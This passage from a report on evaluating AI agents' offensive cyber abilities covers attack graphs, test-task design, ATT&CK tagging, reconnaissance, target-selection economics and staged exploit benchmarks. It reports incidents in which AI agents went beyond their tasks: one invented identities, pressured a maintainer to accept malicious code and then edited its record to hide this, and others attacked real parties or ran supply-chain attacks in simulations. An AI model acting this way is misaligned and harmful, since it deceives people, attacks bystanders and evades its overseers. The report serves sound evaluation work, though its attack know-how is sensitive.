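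To find out where agents failed, Singer and colleagues drew reference graphs by hand and wrote down a correct set of commands for each. They stored each command's output and searched the agents' output for the same keywords. One network is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, in which intruders found unencrypted passwords on a web server and used them to reach 48 databases. Getting all the data takes 246 tasks, many presumably the same few steps repeated for each database. A score that counted every task equally would therefore give far more weight to copying the databases than to finding the passwords.

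The best of the conventional agents they tested completed between 1% and 30% of the tasks, depending on the model. On the two networks where it did best, between 47% and 90% of the tasks it attempted were irrelevant to the goal. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the graph let the researchers distinguish an agent that was working on the wrong task from one that had chosen the right task but got a command wrong.

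The keyword method can miss a valid solution that produces different output. Singer and colleagues acknowledged this and checked the logs by hand. The risk was fairly small on MHBench because most of its networks have only one successful path. Having only one path also makes those networks unlike the furniture company, and a poor test of whether an agent can choose between routes or recover when one is blocked. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) also scores agents by subtask but accepts other valid routes, which requires people to review full transcripts. Evaluators can reduce this work by checking the result of an action rather than how the agent achieved it, as in the table above.

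*GARAGE* (2026) applies a stricter rule to attack paths that language models write down but do not carry out. Once one step is invalid, every later step counts as failed. A five-step path with a broken third step gets at most 24 of the 60 points for completeness, even if its last two steps are sound. This is reasonable for judging whether a plan would work, since an attacker stuck at step three never reaches step four. But it loses useful information about separate abilities. An agent that can do every step except the third needs help only with that step, which a human accomplice might be able to provide.

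### What a graph leaves out

Building an attack graph requires detailed knowledge of the network. MulVAL, for example, needs a scan of every machine, the firewall rules and a list of who has which accounts. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes having to supply such facts and rules as a practical obstacle to using these tools with AI agents. Evaluators can look up the settings of a range they built, but not those of the thousands of real companies an attacker might choose, so a probability calculated from a range's graph applies only to that range.

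Drawing a graph by hand is slow, and Sheyner and colleagues considered it impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. A program can build a much larger graph, but the graph is exhaustive only for the network and actions that someone described to the program. MulVAL's scans cover software and settings, so its graph would omit an attack that starts with a phone call to the accounts department unless somebody wrote a rule for it. Schneier's trees can include bribes and threats as well as technical attacks, but only if the analyst thinks of them. He recommends having someone else extend the tree, possibly over several months, and says it may still miss an attack.

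Attack graphs also leave out unknown software flaws, an important gap if AI agents become good at finding them. Ou and colleagues partly address this by letting an analyst add hypothetical flaws to MulVAL and see what an attacker could then reach. On a network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, checking every single flaw took 12 seconds, and checking every pair took 273 seconds. An evaluator could use this to find the programs in which a new flaw would open a route to the goal, then test whether an agent can find flaws in similar programs.

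Omitting routes from an attack graph biases the estimate of an agent's overall probability of success downward. If the agent's scores on the listed routes are accurate, adding another route that it can try without harming its chances on the others can only raise that probability. A low estimate from an incomplete graph is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from the agent. Complete runs can help evaluators find missing routes, particularly on a range such as Zero Energy, whose designers planted no route. When an agent reaches the goal by a route that is not in the graph, the evaluators can add the new actions and write tasks for them.

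## Writing test tasks and tagging them to techniques

An attack graph shows which actions need tests, but two evaluators can turn the same action into tasks of very different difficulty. Readers can learn little about a task's difficulty from its label, so evaluators have to make several design choices deliberately and write them down.

### Writing one task

For the step where the outsider finds the maintenance password on the dealer server, the evaluator starts by naming the sub-capability narrowly, as "finding a working password among thousands of ordinary files". An agent that fails has then failed at something specific. "Credential access" would be too broad, since it also includes guessing passwords.

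The evaluator then builds the server and saves a copy so that every run starts from the same state. The files should include some irrelevant ones and an expired password, because otherwise the agent has little to search through. Someone also has to show that the task can be solved. For *CyberPersistBench*, a set of 203 tasks about keeping access to a machine, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked a human-written solution to every task. It also helps to run the task with an agent that does nothing, which should fail.

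The evaluator next decides what to tell the agent. Chen and colleagues describe each task by the access the agent starts with, the state of the system, the objective, and the checks that decide success. The agent receives the first three but not the checks. In the password task, the agent needs to know that it controls the server and that it has to reach the second machine. If the evaluator adds that the password is in a settings file, the agent has much less searching to do, so the result belongs in a separate column.

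The check should test the end state, so a program can try the password on the second machine. A check that searched the agent's commands instead might pass an agent that opened the right file but overlooked the password. The agent's claim that it has finished doesn't count either, because agents sometimes report success mistakenly.

End-state checks also need care. Chen and colleagues' program cancels the agent's original login, restarts services or reboots the machine, and then tests whether the agent's foothold still works. It uses a new random code after each interruption, so an old log entry can't pass for a live foothold, and it confirms that the machine's legitimate services are undamaged. DeepSeek-V4-pro's footholds survived every interruption in 40.9% of tasks, but the model passed only 37.9% of tasks because some of the surviving footholds broke the other rules.

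The budget can change the result as much as the task does. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed 30 commands per challenge, while *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) capped spending at $3 per attempt and counted attempts that exceeded the cap as failures. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no observed plateau. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its budget, and evaluators who can afford it should report scores at two or three budgets.

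Finally, the evaluator records how much skill a person would need to do the task. Rodriguez and colleagues had experts sort challenges into four levels, from "Strawman", which tests little more than following instructions, to "Hard", which is difficult even for experienced practitioners. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of competition challenges, measures difficulty by the time human teams took, which was 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest task.

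Measured times are better than guesses, but neither shows how hard a task is for an AI model. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) included a task much like the search for the maintenance password, in which the administrator's password appeared in plain text in a very long record of typed commands. According to the team's blog post on 3CB, they expected this task to be very easy, but agents solved it in only 3% of runs, possibly because the surrounding commands distracted them.

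The record should also include what help the person is assumed to have. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes publicly available agents solving a set of CTF challenges in under an hour each and for less than $20 in total. Both novices and fairly advanced users had failed to solve some of those challenges with help from 2025 chatbots. Such a task could fairly be labelled "needs an expert" for a person working alone, but not for a person using one of these agents.

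### Tagging the task and checking the tags

Tags link the finished task to ATT&CK techniques. The password task would get the tag for unsecured credentials, a technique under Credential Access. The agent also has to look through folders, which is a Discovery technique, so the evaluator should mark which techniques the task requires and which an agent just happens to use. One way to decide is to block a technique and see whether anyone can still solve the task.

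Experts often disagree about tags. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques, after people cross-checked labels on incident reports in six rounds. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports 0.76, also for labels on attack reports. Test tasks are probably easier to tag, because the designer knows what is on the machine, but these figures are still a good reason to have a second person tag each task without seeing the first person's answer, and a third settle any differences. Logs of successful runs provide another check. If most successful runs never use the tagged technique, the tag is wrong or the task has a shortcut.

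One tag can change how many tactics a benchmark covers. Anurin and colleagues say that the 15 challenges in their benchmark, 3CB, cover all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. In one challenge, the agent creates a signing key and uses it to sign a program. Their list of challenges puts this one under Defense Evasion, but their results give it the technique number for Develop Capabilities, which belongs to Resource Development. No other challenge on the list comes under Resource Development, so 3CB covers 13 tactics with the first label and 14 with the second. The paper describes an expert rating every ATT&CK technique before the team chose its challenges, but it doesn't describe an independent check of the finished tags.

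Tags can also become outdated as ATT&CK changes, so each one needs its ATT&CK version beside it. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which covers labels for software flaws, also recommends keeping the original identifiers and having a person review each update to a newer version. 3CB used version 15.1, so its Defense Evasion tags would need such a review.

### Two benchmarks built around ATT&CK

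Anurin and colleagues designed 3CB because most earlier benchmarks collected existing competition challenges. Those challenges fall into categories such as cryptography and may not cover an intrusion. The team wrote new challenges so that models could not have memorised the solutions, and withheld the four hardest. Each challenge runs in one or more containers, and the agent types into a simulated terminal until it finds a flag or runs out of turns.

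The evaluation covered 14 models, each run at least ten times on every challenge with each set of instructions. A model counted as capable of a challenge if it succeeded at least once with any instructions, because a determined attacker could keep adjusting the setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it had to write its commands in XML rather than JSON, another common text format. The choice of format is unrelated to hacking, so such a large difference suggests that some of the recorded failures came from the setup.

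Those scores are now out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the top score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. 3CB remains useful mainly as an example of how to build a benchmark from a list of techniques.

MITRE's own researchers took a broader approach in *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for designing tests of offensive cyber ability, along with three trial benchmarks. The method places every test on three scales: the area of capability, the way someone uses the model (such as to answer an operator's questions or to help direct the operation), and the amount of reasoning required. An earlier talk on the project, *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), set out these scales. They usefully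 supplement an ATT&CK tag, because knowing about a technique and carrying it out are different abilities.

The three benchmarks differ accordingly:

- **TACTL** is a multiple-choice test written by a specialist in simulated attacks. The program changes details of the scenario each time to discourage memorisation.
- **BloodHound Equivalency** gives the model a description of an invented Windows network and asks questions such as which groups the most valuable targets belong to. The evaluators compare its answers with those of BloodHound, an established tool for mapping such networks.
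- **CyberLayer** is a simulated network in which the model chooses from more than 60 actions based on real tools. In one test it had to move from one machine to another, and the evaluators counted how many actions it took.

DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90% of the TACTL questions correctly in early 2025, so the test can do little to distinguish newer models. One TACTL scenario covers 46 techniques across all 14 tactics, several times as many techniques as 3CB, but a model can pass it by answering questions, without operating a computer.

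3CB tests persistence with a single challenge, in which the agent adds its own login key to a machine, connects, and reads a file. In more recent work, Chen and colleagues devote all 203 of their tasks to persistence. The five models they tested on a common setup in 2026 passed between 27.6% and 42.4% of the tasks, even though a task counted as passed if one of three attempts succeeded. Depending on the model, the agent failed 25% to 52% of the tasks at the first stage because it never produced correct files, such as a working script or configuration file. In another 12% to 20%, it produced correct files but did not get the system to register them.

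### Why a coverage count misleads

A coverage count is the number of listed techniques that at least one test task touches. Rodriguez and colleagues list the techniques in their evaluations under each phase. Such a list helps to find gaps, but the total is easy to misread. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, records GPT-4o's result on 3CB as a 73% success rate with "100% (15/15)" coverage. Anurin and colleagues, however, count one challenge per tactic as covering 14 techniques, about 7% of the 202 that ATT&CK listed at the time.

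Even techniques counted as covered may be barely tested, because each can have many procedures of unequal difficulty. Adding a security control, for example, can make a task much harder without changing its ATT&CK tag. Chen and colleagues gave 128 of their tasks ordinary controls, such as requiring a valid signature before a program can run, and the models passed only 5.5% to 13.3% of them.

A task can also involve a technique without requiring the agent to be good at it. 3CB has a challenge called "spearphish", named after the practice of sending a deceptive email to a chosen person. The agent is told in advance that the target opens every link it receives, so it doesn't have to deceive anyone. The challenge tests a real skill, setting up a link and reading the response, but a high score isn't evidence that the agent could fool someone in the furniture company's accounts department.

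Techniques differ in importance as well. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score, with a correlation of 0.27. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Anthropic devised the score, and the sample contains only attackers it caught, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Still, a group that broke into government targets in several countries received the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

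According to Guru and colleagues, that group stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages together and decide what to do next. ATT&CK has no technique number for this, or for recovering from a failed step or abandoning a useless server, so a suite could include every technique in the catalogue and still fail to test these abilities. Some newer tests measure them directly. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* examines whether a model chooses well between branches and recovers when the system is in an unexpected state. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) records retries and cases where an agent moves on before finishing a step.

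### Two suites with the same count

Suppose two evaluators each write a suite of 12 tasks, with each task testing a different technique. Suite A covers reconnaissance, preparation and breaking in, and its last task ends when the agent controls the dealer server. Suite B has five tasks up to that point and seven on what follows, including finding passwords, lateral movement and copying out records. Now imagine two agents, one excellent at breaking in but helpless inside a network, and the other poor at breaking in but excellent once inside.

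| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques up to the foothold | 12 | 5 |
| Techniques after the foothold | 0 | 7 |
| **Coverage count** | **12** | **12** |
| Solved by the agent that is good at breaking in | 12 | 5 |
| Solved by the agent that is good inside | 4 | 9 |

The suites rank the agents in opposite orders. The agent with a perfect score on suite A would get control of the dealer server, find nothing worth stealing there, and stop. The agent that solved only a third of suite A could be more dangerous to the furniture company if a human attacker broke in first and handed it the foothold.

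### What to report beside the count

The remedy is a short table with a row for each tactic. These invented results show how it might look:

| Tactic | Techniques touched | Independent tasks | Typical time for a skilled person | Average success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 2 | 8 | 50 minutes | 60% |
| Credential Access | 1 | 10 | 30 minutes | 75% |
| Lateral Movement | 2 | 2 | 3 hours | 0% |
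| Exfiltration | 0 | 0 | – | Not tested |

Tasks are independent if solving one doesn't largely determine whether an agent can solve the others. Ten copies of the password task with different file names are closer to one task than to ten. The number of independent tasks matters most when an agent fails. An agent that can solve half of all lateral movement tasks would still fail two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time, so the zero in the table is weak evidence of inability. Failing ten independent tasks would be stronger evidence, because an agent that can solve 26% of such tasks would fail all ten only about 5% of the time.

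Difficulty needs its own column because a total gives every solved task equal weight. The 3CB website labels a model "high potential risk" if it has solved 13 or more challenges and "limited potential risk" if it has solved eight to 12. A model that solved the eight easiest would get the same label as one that solved the eight hardest.

Success rates depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task has a 27% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. Both figures are valid, but an attacker who sets off an alarm on the first attempt may not get nine more. Evaluators could also require a minimum success rate before counting a technique as within the agent's abilities. *CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks after the fact, counts a type of attack as supported only if the system succeeds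 on at least 80% of the examples of that type, although success there means only that the output file compiles.

Leaving blocked tasks out of the denominator can also make a pass rate misleading. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6-sol passed 81 of 203 tasks (39.9%) when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool and 86 (42.4%) in the common setup. The reported Codex rate is 44.8%, higher than the common setup's, because it excludes 22 tasks that Codex's safety rules blocked in all three attempts. Evaluators should give both Codex percentages, since the lower one measures what the product allowed and the higher one is closer to what the model could do.

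The table should come with a reason for each untested tactic. 3CB left out social manipulation because other benchmarks covered it. Its expert had also rated techniques partly by how hard they would be to simulate, and gave the highest difficulty rating to those that need simulated people. These reasons are sensible for a small team, but they bias a suite towards techniques that can be simulated in a container.

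## Testing reconnaissance, target selection and attack infrastructure

The outsider at the furniture company spent several days reading before connecting to any of its machines. Many attackers also rent a server to work from, register a domain or open accounts under false names. Published tests measure little of this, even though much of it is reading and writing, which AI models do well.

ATT&CK lists information gathering under Reconnaissance and preparation, including the creation of false identities, under Resource Development. Neither category covers choosing whom to attack. Techniques such as Gather Victim Host Information, which Rodriguez and colleagues list among those in their evaluation, apply after the victim has been chosen. An evaluator who writes tests only from ATT&CK could easily miss target selection, so it should have its own entry in the test plan.

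### Why tests leave this work out

Most tasks specify the target. According to OpenAI, when AISI tested seven models on two ranges in July 2026, the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. Irregular's tests on real software and hardware also give the agent a concrete security objective. Even in Zero Energy, the evaluators chose the company. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, but this is no evidence about whether they would have picked a good target themselves.

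Other suites also skip the early work. AISI's ranges begin at network access, and the skills AISI mentions for its narrow tasks are vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. 3CB's only candidate for Resource Development is the challenge about creating a signing key, which an agent can solve without obtaining a server, a domain or an identity.

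Evaluators have good reason to name the target, because an agent that is free to choose its own may choose a real victim. A hired tester's contract also names the target.

Grading is also harder because reconnaissance produces a list that may be partly wrong and is probably incomplete, rather than a flag that the agent either finds or doesn't. Rodriguez and colleagues included information gathering in their 2025 benchmark but still counted success by whether the agent found a flag. This works when the job is to find one hidden thing, but it gives no credit for a useful map of the company's machines and no penalty for including machines that belong to somebody else.

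The most realistic test would give an agent a real company as its target and access to the open internet. However, the company's employees would not have agreed to take part, and the agent might do more than gather information. In the July tests, agents had internet access to download tools. They took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI now requires a justification before it gives an agent internet access. Tests meant to run offline can still reach the internet by mistake, as Anthropic found in four incidents involving Claude.

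Live targets are difficult to test on even when nothing goes wrong. Staff leave and servers move, so evaluators never have a complete list of correct answers and can't give next year's model the same test.

### An invented company with known facts

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by inventing the company. They put its website, job adverts, staff profiles and reachable machines on a closed network and record every fact they plant. They should also plant misleading material, such as references to a company with a similar name, a former employee and a server that no longer exists.

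The agent's list then has two scores. Precision is the share of the reported items that are correct, and recall is the share of the real items that the agent found. A common way to combine them is the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the furniture company has 20 machines reachable from the internet and two agents look for them:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
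| Machines reported | 16 | 10 |
| Correct | 12 | 9 |
| Precision | 75% | 90% |
| Recall | 60% | 45% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Found the dealer server | No | Yes |

Agent A has the higher F1 score, but agent B found the only server an attacker could use to get in. Evaluators should therefore mark the useful facts in advance and report recall on those facts separately.

Low precision can waste the attacker's time, and a wrong entry may also send the attack to a bystander. Something like this happened in July, when an agent attacked a software repository that it "appeared to mistakenly believe was connected to the task", according to AISI's technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. A test could count such errors separately from harmless ones, such as listing a server that no longer exists.

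Searching for information about an invented company is easier than searching the real web because there are few invented pages, though evaluators can mix them into a saved copy of many real pages. No model has read about the company in training, so the test measures searching fairly but leaves out anything a model might already know about a real firm. An organisation can instead volunteer its own systems. AISI's engineering team, for example, used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. In a test like that, staff can measure precision by checking whatever the agent finds, but they can't measure recall because nobody has a full list of what there was to find.

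Evaluators also have to weigh accuracy against time and money. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest comparing an AI's time with that of people and of tools without AI, and measuring whether it can repeat a task across many targets. The comparison with ordinary tools matters here because scanning programs already find exposed machines quickly. An AI agent adds more when it connects a machine with information from another source, such as a line in a job advert.

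The cost per usable target combines these measures. It is the agent's total spending, including on failed leads, divided by the number of targets that pass a follow-up check. The check can be the next task in the attack graph. For example, taking control of the dealer server starts from the server's address, so the evaluator can begin that task with the address the agent reported and see whether it is correct.

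### Choosing whom to attack

To test target selection, evaluators can give an agent the public traces of several invented companies, tell it what the attacker wants, and ask it to rank the companies as targets. The correct ranking depends on the expected return from attacking each company, which is the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The agent would have to estimate these quantities from the traces.

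| Company | Chance of success | Gain | Cost of trying | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1% | $2,000,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Law firm | 10% | $200,000 | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Furniture company | 30% | $50,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Bakery | 60% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $200 |

An attacker with time for two attempts can expect to earn the most, $26,000, by targeting the law firm and the furniture company. An agent that prefers the biggest prizes picks the bank and the law firm, for an expected $19,000, or 73% of the best result. One that prefers easy victims picks the bakery and the furniture company and gets 47%. This percentage is a better score than the number of companies ranked in the right position, because swapping the law firm and the furniture company in the ranking wouldn't change this attacker's expected earnings.

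The test's weak point is that it relies on the evaluators' own numbers. They could estimate the chances of success by building a small cyber range for each company and running the same agent on all of them, but they would still have to assume what an attacker would gain. A spy who wants one firm's designs would also rank the companies quite differently from a thief.

### Obtaining servers, domains and identities

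Infrastructure is easier to grade than reconnaissance because it either works or it doesn't. Evaluators can run an imitation domain registrar, hosting company and email provider on a closed network, then check that the domain leads to the server, the server responds, and the accounts are still active after the providers' fraud checks. They can also record the cost of each working account.

It is also useful to test whether an investigator can link the parts of the attack infrastructure to one another. Ten accounts that can be traced to one another are much less useful to an attacker than ten separate ones. In the 2009 case from Lockheed Martin, a reused internet address helped the defenders recognise the attacker.

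An imitation provider has only the defences its designers thought of, and real providers keep changing theirs. Success in such a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent could get the same accounts from a real provider. Repeated failure against simple checks would be stronger evidence that it could not.

### Evidence of ability and of use

A test can show that an agent can do this work, while a report on real attackers shows that somebody used AI for it. Neither shows whether an agent is inclined to do it unasked.

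The evidence on ability is limited and mostly old. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 11.11% of the information-gathering challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues gave it, a rate consistent with one success in nine. The model is now far behind the best. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for collecting intelligence from public sources, reports that GPT4All, an open model that people can run on their own machines, had an F1 score of 0.90 at classifying texts. But the model systematically failed to pick out the actors' names, threat indicators and technical details in them, which an attacker needs more than sorted documents. These were tasks for threat analysts, though, and the survey places them in the first wave of work with language models, before autonomous agents.

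A more recent case suggests much greater ability. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This was reconnaissance against a real organisation, but the agent began inside that organisation's own system, and a single case doesn't provide a success rate.

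As evidence of how attackers use AI, the 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues draws on Google's records of their attempts, which include researching targets' infrastructure and staff and creating fake company profiles. The records show that attackers want this kind of help, but not whether the AI's answers were good or affected which victims the attackers chose. The paper classifies the fake profiles as weaponization because the kill chain has no phase for building an identity. In ATT&CK, they would belong under Resource Development.

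The July incident is harder to classify. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained an open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. The incident is evidence of inclination under those conditions, because nobody had asked for any of this, and also of ability, because the accounts worked on a real service. The deception failed because the maintainer refused the code, and the agent had probably chosen the wrong project.

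### GPT-6 Astra's fake identities

AISI then built a test of whether other models would behave in the same way. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes giving OpenAI's model a hard cyber challenge in an environment that other language models generated as the challenge went on. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real targets rely on. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. No action reached a real system.

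In some runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project that was outside the task. It first made legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust, and it invented people to deceive them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives UK AISI's pre-release results. The model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, takes the higher figure from the report AISI published on 28 September. The 12% and 29.2% figures are separate counts, so the difference between them is not a trend. Neither measures how often the model invented people, which was only one of several things it did.

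These results show what the models are inclined to do. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra did such things more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, a fair comparison if all three faced the same scenarios. The results are much weaker evidence of what the models are able to do, because a language model played the developers and decided whether to believe the invented people. Real developers may be more suspicious, as the maintainer in July was.

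These results are uncertain evidence even of what the model is inclined to do. GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that no real people are involved, it may never attack outside a test. But OpenAI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their task.

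The drop from 60 runs to two is encouraging for a company that wants its own agents to stay within their instructions. But it is irrelevant when a criminal instructs the agent to attack, because the agent then needs only the ability to do so, not an inclination to do it without being told.

### Whether cheap phases matter

One could argue that evaluators are right to neglect reconnaissance, target selection and attack infrastructure because these steps are already easy. Reading a website takes little effort, and domains and email accounts are cheap. Making these steps easier with AI wouldn't help an attacker who can't break in. The opposing view is that easier reconnaissance lets attackers examine far more organisations, and so changes who gets attacked.

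The disagreement is partly about whether to count the search for a target. Suppose a person's time to look into one company costs $200, and the attack itself costs $3,000, as for the furniture company in the table above. If the attacker has already chosen the company, reconnaissance is about 6% of the total cost. Now suppose only one company in 50 is as promising as the furniture company. Looking into 50 companies to find one costs $10,000, which is 77% of the total and reduces the expected return from $12,000 to $2,000. If an agent can look into each company for $2, the search costs $100 and the expected return is $11,900.

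On these numbers, the first view is right about a spy with a fixed list of targets, who saves less than $200 on each, but wrong about a thief who will steal from anyone. The furniture company would lose most of the protection it had from being too uninteresting to investigate.

The calculation probably exaggerates the change, because a thief wouldn't research 50 companies by hand if a scanning program could rule out most of them first. AI mainly reduces the work of the next step, finding out which of the remaining companies have something worth stealing. The number of intrusions may not rise much either. If attackers are short of people who can work inside a network, better target selection will mostly change which companies they attack.

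The evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle how large this effect is. Google's records show attackers researching targets, but not how many companies they considered and rejected. Evaluators could learn more by giving an agent 50 invented companies, then 5,000, and checking whether the cost per usable target stays low and the agent still chooses well.

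## Testing exploit development stage by stage

After choosing a target, an attacker needs a way in. The outsider took control of the furniture company's dealer server through a known flaw. If someone had already published an exploit for that flaw, the outsider only had to run it, but otherwise had to write one, which is called exploit development.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. An N-day, like the one in the dealer server, is already public, but some owners haven't installed the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fix itself shows attackers where to look. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, a task that used to take weeks.

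### From a crash to control

Exploit development suits stage-by-stage testing because a program can check most of the intermediate results.

| Result | What the agent has achieved | How evaluators can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | An input that triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program | The input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one |
| Triage | A correct judgement of whether an attacker could use the flaw | Compare the agent's verdicts with those of experts, on a mixture of exploitable and harmless flaws |
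| Primitive | A limited effect under the agent's control, such as reading or writing a chosen place in memory | The agent reads a random number that the grading program has just put there |
| Code execution | The program runs instructions that the agent chose | The instructions do something that ordinary input could not |
| Code execution on a protected target | The same, with the usual protections switched on | Repeat the check on the version that people actually use |

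Two protections matter most here. Address randomisation puts a program's code and data in different places each time it starts, so an attacker can't rely on knowing where anything is. A sandbox confines part of a program, so an attacker who controls that part can't reach the rest.

A crash is weak evidence of an ability to break in. If the outsider could only crash the dealer server, dealers would be unable to check their orders until someone restarted it, but the outsider would still have no foothold. A proof of concept, a small demonstration that a flaw is real, often goes no further than a crash. As Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, it shows that someone can reach the flaw, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. Code execution is much stronger evidence, though the result may not carry over to software in normal use if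 the evaluators switched off the protections.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit development into 16 checkpoints in five tiers. It tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no proof of concept. V8's normal protections stay on. Each attempt lasts at most 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

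The lowest tier requires only that the agent's input run the lines of code that the fix changed, which is easy for an agent that has read the fix. For the higher tiers, the grading program uses new random values and repeats each check three times with memory arranged differently, and the agent gets credit only if it passes all three. This rule denied credit to 429 submissions with hard-coded memory addresses, but it also does so to exploits that work only some of the time.

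Lee and Brumley tested nine models, three times on each flaw. For three of the models, this table gives the number of flaws on which at least one attempt reached each tier. It splits the top tier in two:

| Result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the fix changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained a primitive inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
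| Gained a primitive outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program to a chosen address | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran chosen code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at the second row would make GPT-5.5 look about three-quarters as capable as Mythos Preview, but the difference is far larger in the last row.

The table also gives approximate conditional success rates, if we assume an agent that reached one tier on a flaw had also reached all the lower ones. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 21 of the 35 flaws (60%) where it had a primitive inside the sandbox, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's rate for this step at close to 100%, but they counted only the flaws where it eventually escaped.

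Small differences between models mean little, because the test setup also affects the results. When the evaluators' software reminded models to submit their work and keep going, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained a primitive inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

### CyberGym and ExploitGym

*CyberGym* (2025) mainly tests reproduction. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark includes 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The best agents reproduced about 20% in 2025, and by June 2026 GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

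Scores may have little room left to improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It adds that the instructions don't make clear that the agent must use the flaw described, so an agent can fail a task by crashing the program in some other way.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of CyberGym, uses 920 flaws to test whether agents can find a flaw, write a proof of concept and repair the code. "End-to-end" in the title refers to these steps, so a high score would not show that an agent can run its own code on the target.

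*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent an input that already triggers a flaw and asks for a working exploit. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193), the core of that operating system. To succeed, the agent has to run code that reads a protected flag, and a second AI agent, the judge, then checks that it used the intended flaw. Of the two judges tested, one agreed with human experts in all 58 cases compared and the other in 56.

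GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, less than half its CyberGym score. Part of the gap exists because some of ExploitGym's flaws don't allow code execution. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% do, even with protections off. If the true figure is 65%, the model's score is about three-fifths of the highest possible score.

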